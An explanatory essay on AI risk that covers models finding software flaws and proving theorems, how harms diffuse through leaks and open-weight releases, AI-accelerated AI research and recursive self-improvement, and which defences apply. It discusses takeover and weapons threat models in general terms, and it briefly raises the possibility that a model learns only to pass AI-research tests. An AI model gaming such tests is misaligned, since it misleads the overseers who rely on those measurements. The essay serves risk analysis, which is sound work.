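Neither column shows that a model is better than the best experts. Someone had already found the published flaws, and a model may have read about some of them in training. OpenAI's score comes from different tasks, so it isn't comparable with the others.

Finding flaws that everyone had missed is better evidence. In the spring, an earlier Mythos model found one that had survived for 27 years in widely used code. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that the model was better than some of the best human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, or at least close to the very best. Mozilla's engineers have used several generations of Claude to harden the Firefox browser, and each round left fewer and subtler flaws. Even so, Mythos 5.2 found flaws at about twice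 the rate of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security.

The model may have found the 27-year-old flaw by searching for longer than a human expert would, rather than by having more insight. Suppose an expert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a particular flaw in an hour of reading. Nobody spends 10,000 hours on one piece of old code that everyone trusts, but a company can easily have many copies of a model read it for that many hours in total. However, automated tools had already run millions of tests on the code without finding the flaw, so the model also needed enough understanding to try the right kinds of ideas.

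*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note on an evaluator's website, found that databases of known flaws were growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers had used. Growth was also slower for severe flaws than for minor ones. Attackers' use of flaws has probably lagged behind discovery partly because defenders are doing much of the searching, and attackers may not need new flaws when old ones still work. But the figures predate GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show what happens when models can also carry out the attack.

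Searching for a way into a live network is harder because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of getting in and a 1% chance of alerting defenders, who then end the attack. The intruder would get in before being noticed only about 9% of the time, however many tries it planned. On a private copy of the same software, with no one watching, success would be nearly certain after a few thousand tries. A model that is far better than experts at finding flaws may therefore have a much smaller advantage in using them against defenders who are watching.

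### New ideas or a better search?

One explanation for these results is that current systems can produce ideas that go beyond their training data. Another is that they mostly recombine what people already know, and that this is enough to outperform the experts wherever a computer can check the answers.

There is good evidence that the models are inventive. In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he had set up the combination of two ideas behind the Riemann proof, but that Claude then far outpaced him. In another October result, on whether a computer can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, the model found a way around the step that had blocked human mathematicians. After OpenAI's model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May, human researchers took only a week to adapt its technique to another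 major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This suggests that the technique was new to them.

But many of the most surprising results contained familiar parts. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a trick of his own in the solutions to two October problems that he thought could hardly be less related. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper that ruled out zeros in a quarter of Riemann's strip describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Swanson also combined existing findings when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, but the newer searches work on a much larger scale and use a checker to discard the failures.

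Some evidence fits both explanations. In late November, Claude proved that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, a question open since 1979. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human would have thought of using the mathematical tools Claude chose. Shashua runs a company that builds AI for such problems, so he has an interest in their seeming important. Even if he is right, a system could have chosen those tools by recombining methods that people had written down.

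Blind search is at most part of the explanation. OpenAI's model usually got one prompt and about three hours of computing per solution, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw a public model solve on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on. Much of the search probably took place in training, which made the model good at choosing what to try. It may also test and discard many ideas in its reasoning before it answers.

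Recombination guided by a great deal of checked practice therefore seems the better explanation for most of the results, though perhaps not all. The two explanations also become harder to separate over time, because when a checker confirms something new and developers train the next model on it, that model learns something no human supplied. A system that started out interpolating can go beyond human knowledge this way, step by step, but only in fields where checking is possible.

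### Which dangers would come first

If the models succeed in mathematics because they are inventive in general, that success should carry over to designing weapons or planning a takeover, and the dangers could arrive in almost any order. If they succeed because their answers can be checked automatically, the dangers should arrive roughly in order of how quickly and safely attackers can test their attempts. The estimates below are rough.

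| Task | How an attacker tests an attempt | Time per test | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an encryption method on paper | A proof checker or a calculation | Seconds to a day | Almost nothing |
| Finding flaws in software | Running a private copy | Seconds to minutes | Almost nothing |
| Improving an AI system | Training it and measuring the result | Hours to weeks | Computing time |
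| Designing a novel biological weapon | Laboratory experiments | Days to months | Money, delay and some risk of discovery |
| Breaking into a defended network | Trying it on the real target | Minutes to weeks | May alert the defenders |
| Taking over a state | Only by doing it | Months to years | Probably the end of the attempt |

In 2026, AI produced results beyond those of the experts in mathematics and software, while its record in biology was weaker. This fits the explanation based on checking. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that the pattern will continue, with AI surpassing experts in fields that rest on deduction before those that need experiments. But a generally inventive system might show the same pattern for a while, because developers have put great effort into mathematics and programming, and a brilliant biological idea could wait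 months for someone to test it.

AI research is the most worrying entry near the top of the table. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that such skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Even then, AI research might be within reach, because much of it is mathematics and code. Its tests are slower and more expensive than a proof checker, though, and a model that scores well on them may only have learned to pass them.

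Biology's position in the table could change even if the models' reasoning did not improve. An accurate computer simulation of a biological property would cut a test from weeks to minutes, and a robotic laboratory could run hundreds of experiments at once. If checking limits AI in biology, the arrival of those tools would be a better early warning of novel weapons than an AI proof of another famous theorem. If general inventiveness is spreading, the warning would instead be a model whose biological ideas keep turning out to be right when they are first tested.

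## How each route can open the other

Making a discovery is usually much harder than repeating it. If a leading group uses AI to find a new way of causing harm, the ceiling of capability rises, and once the method gets out, people who couldn't have found it themselves can use it too. Breadth might also raise the ceiling, since many AI systems that are each only as good as an ordinary researcher could together build one that is better than any researcher.

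### From one discovery to many users

The WannaCry attack is an example of the first link. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built an exploit, a tool for breaking in through the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Four weeks later, attackers combined it with ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment. WannaCry spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

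Finding the flaw and building the exploit took great skill, but the attackers' own work was poor. They left in a kill switch that a security researcher triggered by accident within hours, and they collected less than $200,000. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, so the attackers were not really beginners. But ordinary criminals later used the same exploit to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The agency's discovery had raised the limit on how severe an attack could be, and the leak let others get closer to that limit.

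Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. The research group Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The group's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for a widely used browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

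The biologist Kevin Esvelt made a related argument about viruses in 2022. Some researchers want to find out which animal viruses could cause a pandemic, so that health authorities can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Esvelt objects that thousands of people already have the skill to assemble a virus and mainly lack knowledge of which one would spread. A credible paper identifying such a virus would give all of them the power to misuse it.

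Whether Esvelt is right depends on how much the same paper would help defenders. Copying a finding takes seconds, while developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years, and nobody can fully test a vaccine against a disease that isn't spreading. But natural pandemics also kill millions, so preventing one would be an enormous benefit. Wider uplift strengthens Esvelt's argument, because each rise in the ceiling is more dangerous when more people have the laboratory skills to use a new discovery.

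Righetti's epidemic model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In that model, a fifth of releases become epidemics, partly because there is only a 40% chance that any known design works. If one does, about half of releases would become epidemics. A paper that publicly identified the working design would raise the share from 20% to about 50%. In the scenario with AI coaching, this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from about 1% to about 2.5%, without anyone gaining laboratory skill. Righetti estimates a smaller rise from an AI system that helps attackers look for a virus, perhaps because many of them would still not find one.

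Publication also extends what interpolative systems can do. Such a system may be unable to reach a discovery by recombining what it was trained on, but once people publish and explain the discovery, it enters the training data of later systems. Interpolative systems can therefore become more dangerous without becoming more inventive, as long as others keep making discoveries.

### How far open-weight models are behind

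AI abilities spread much as discoveries do. A few companies reach a new level of ability with closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models reach it some months later.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for hacking. It tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks with no active defenders. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

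In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. The gap may have stopped narrowing, or the tests may differ. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability, equal to eight points on its capabilities index. But OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which was also an eight-point gain, so the lag looks longer when measured by OpenAI's pace.

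Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

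OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. If a lag of six or seven months held, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear around March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Companies also wait before releasing their best models, which gives defenders extra time if they get early access. Anthropic, for example, finished training the model behind Mythos 5.2 in August or September and released it in November.

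A lag of half a year is long enough to fix a browser and persuade most people to update it. It is probably too short to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations, and much too short to develop and stockpile vaccines. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

### Experts as an early warning

One argument is that experts benefit from a new model before beginners do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a trial shows that beginners can complete dangerous laboratory work, people with partial training may have been using models to get past their own obstacles for years. On this view, a company that waits for beginners to succeed before tightening its safeguards will act too late.

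Suppose a task requires a skill of 60, and three people have skills of 55, 40 and 20. If AI adds ten points to everyone's skill each year, the first person reaches 60 after six months, the second after two years and the third after four. The people closest to the required level reach it first, and their success is an early sign that the others may follow.

The order in which people gain the skill affects when the first sign of danger appears. The number of beginners, which is the usual reason for thinking they matter more, affects how large the danger eventually becomes, as the comparison of one-in-a-million attackers suggested. It is quite possible that experts will give the earliest warning of a danger that comes mostly from beginners.

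A better objection is that AI doesn't help everyone equally. Beginners with AI beat unaided experts on three of Zhang's four written tests, and generalists caught up with specialists in the crop exercise. If AI mainly supplies what experts already know, beginners may gain first and most. Experts probably gain first in laboratory work, where judging advice matters more, but that is less certain than the argument assumes. The warning could also be false, since experts might benefit for years while beginners keep failing for lack of manual skill.

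Expert uplift is harder to measure because experts' experience can vary widely, so a small trial could easily put the better ones in one group. Researchers could instead have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare that person's two results. A result such as "postdoctoral researchers finish 40% faster" would be useful even if no beginner had yet finished.

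### From many average researchers to a better system

People can build a machine that is better than they are at what it does. None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov at chess. Similarly, AI systems with the competence of an average AI researcher might produce a successor that is better than the best researchers, even if no copy ever has a brilliant idea. A company could run very large numbers of them, and because much of AI research can be checked automatically, they could try many small changes and keep the ones that work.

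This would also make the limits of an interpolative system less reassuring. If recombining known methods is enough to build a better training process, interpolative systems could use that process to produce the first system that exceeds its training data.

How much the extra workers speed up research depends on the parts of the job they can't do. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

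1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work eight times as fast, the whole job goes 3.3 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

In *recursive self-improvement*, each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into 24 months. But if each generation is also twice as hard to develop, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months. The disagreement about runaway progress is largely about which effect is stronger.

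### What companies measured in 2026

OpenAI's agents are getting much better at some research tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes.

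These rates are too low for agents to reliably finish long projects without people. An agent that completes each task 46% of the time would complete five in a row only 2% of the time. But OpenAI's researchers correct the failures, and 27 of 28 told the company they would rather have its latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That comes close to the description of High capability in OpenAI's framework.

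The most important ideas still came mainly from people. Researchers credited humans with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some people working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change.

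Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code without significantly speeding up the company's AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though it may reflect newer models.

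The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

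| Company | Pace of progress | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people |
| OpenAI | 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 | Nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks; core ideas mostly human |
| Google DeepMind | Steady, as of October | Most production code, but people involved in 88% of changes |

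The OpenAI figures in the table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT. They suggest that the pace rose by about 17%, but they cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

METR's estimate is less certain than its 95% range implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress at harder ones, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.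 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster.

Claims about individual workers are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence about the company as a whole. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

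The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold at a doubling of its rate of progress. In August the company believed, with less confidence than before, that it was still below that threshold (Benzinga, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated 1.88 for Mythos 5.2, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. The day after releasing that model, Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

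The evidence supports a modest version of the argument better than the full one. AI workers that are mostly no better than a competent researcher seem to be speeding up research that people direct, and the resulting models have surpassed the best experts in some kinds of mathematics and software work. Nobody has shown that such workers could produce a better successor without people supplying most of the important ideas.

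### What could slow this down

Computing power is an obvious limit, because copies of a researcher need it to run, and so do their experiments. In separate questions, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what share of their team's people or computing power they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the people and 30% of the computing power. This weakly suggests that they find computing power scarcer than colleagues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the company's view that computing power could matter more as other obstacles shrink, and that hard-to-automate tasks will take up more of researchers' time.

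Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 experiments a month and one idea in 50 works, so it makes two improvements a month. Ten times as many AI workers proposing ideas of the same quality would not add any improvements, because the laboratory could still test only 100 ideas. But if better judgement raised the success rate to one in 25, the number of improvements would double with no extra workers or computers. Cheaper experiments would also help, and a large number of competent engineers could probably find ways to cut the cost.

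The agents still have weak judgement. They struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. One OpenAI researcher claimed to be better than the models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

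METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or a shortage of better algorithms would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next year. But it changed its mind about these limits several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the lack of clear obstacles as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That extrapolation depends on judgement improving as quickly as performance on tasks a computer can check, and so far judgement has improved more slowly.

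### Which defences act on which route

Filters, identity checks and account bans mainly limit the breadth of uplift, because they keep large numbers of people from using a closed model for harm. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop some of those who get advice anyway. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often remove any remaining safeguards.

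Reducing the danger from the capability ceiling requires controlling the strongest models. Companies can protect the weights from theft, limit who may use the most dangerous abilities and give defenders access first. To limit the acceleration of AI research, governments could require companies to disclose how much AI contributes to their research, as OpenAI proposes, and could place independent evaluators in those companies.

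Slowing the spread of a discovery until defences are ready can help keep one route from opening the other. Researchers can withhold a dangerous finding, and software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Delaying open-weight releases would also help, but it would keep the models from defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach involving OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

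Some defences work whichever route an attack takes. Cleaner indoor air and good masks reduce the spread of any airborne virus, including one nobody has identified. A hospital with offline backups can recover its files from ransomware whether the attack used a new flaw or one that was years old.
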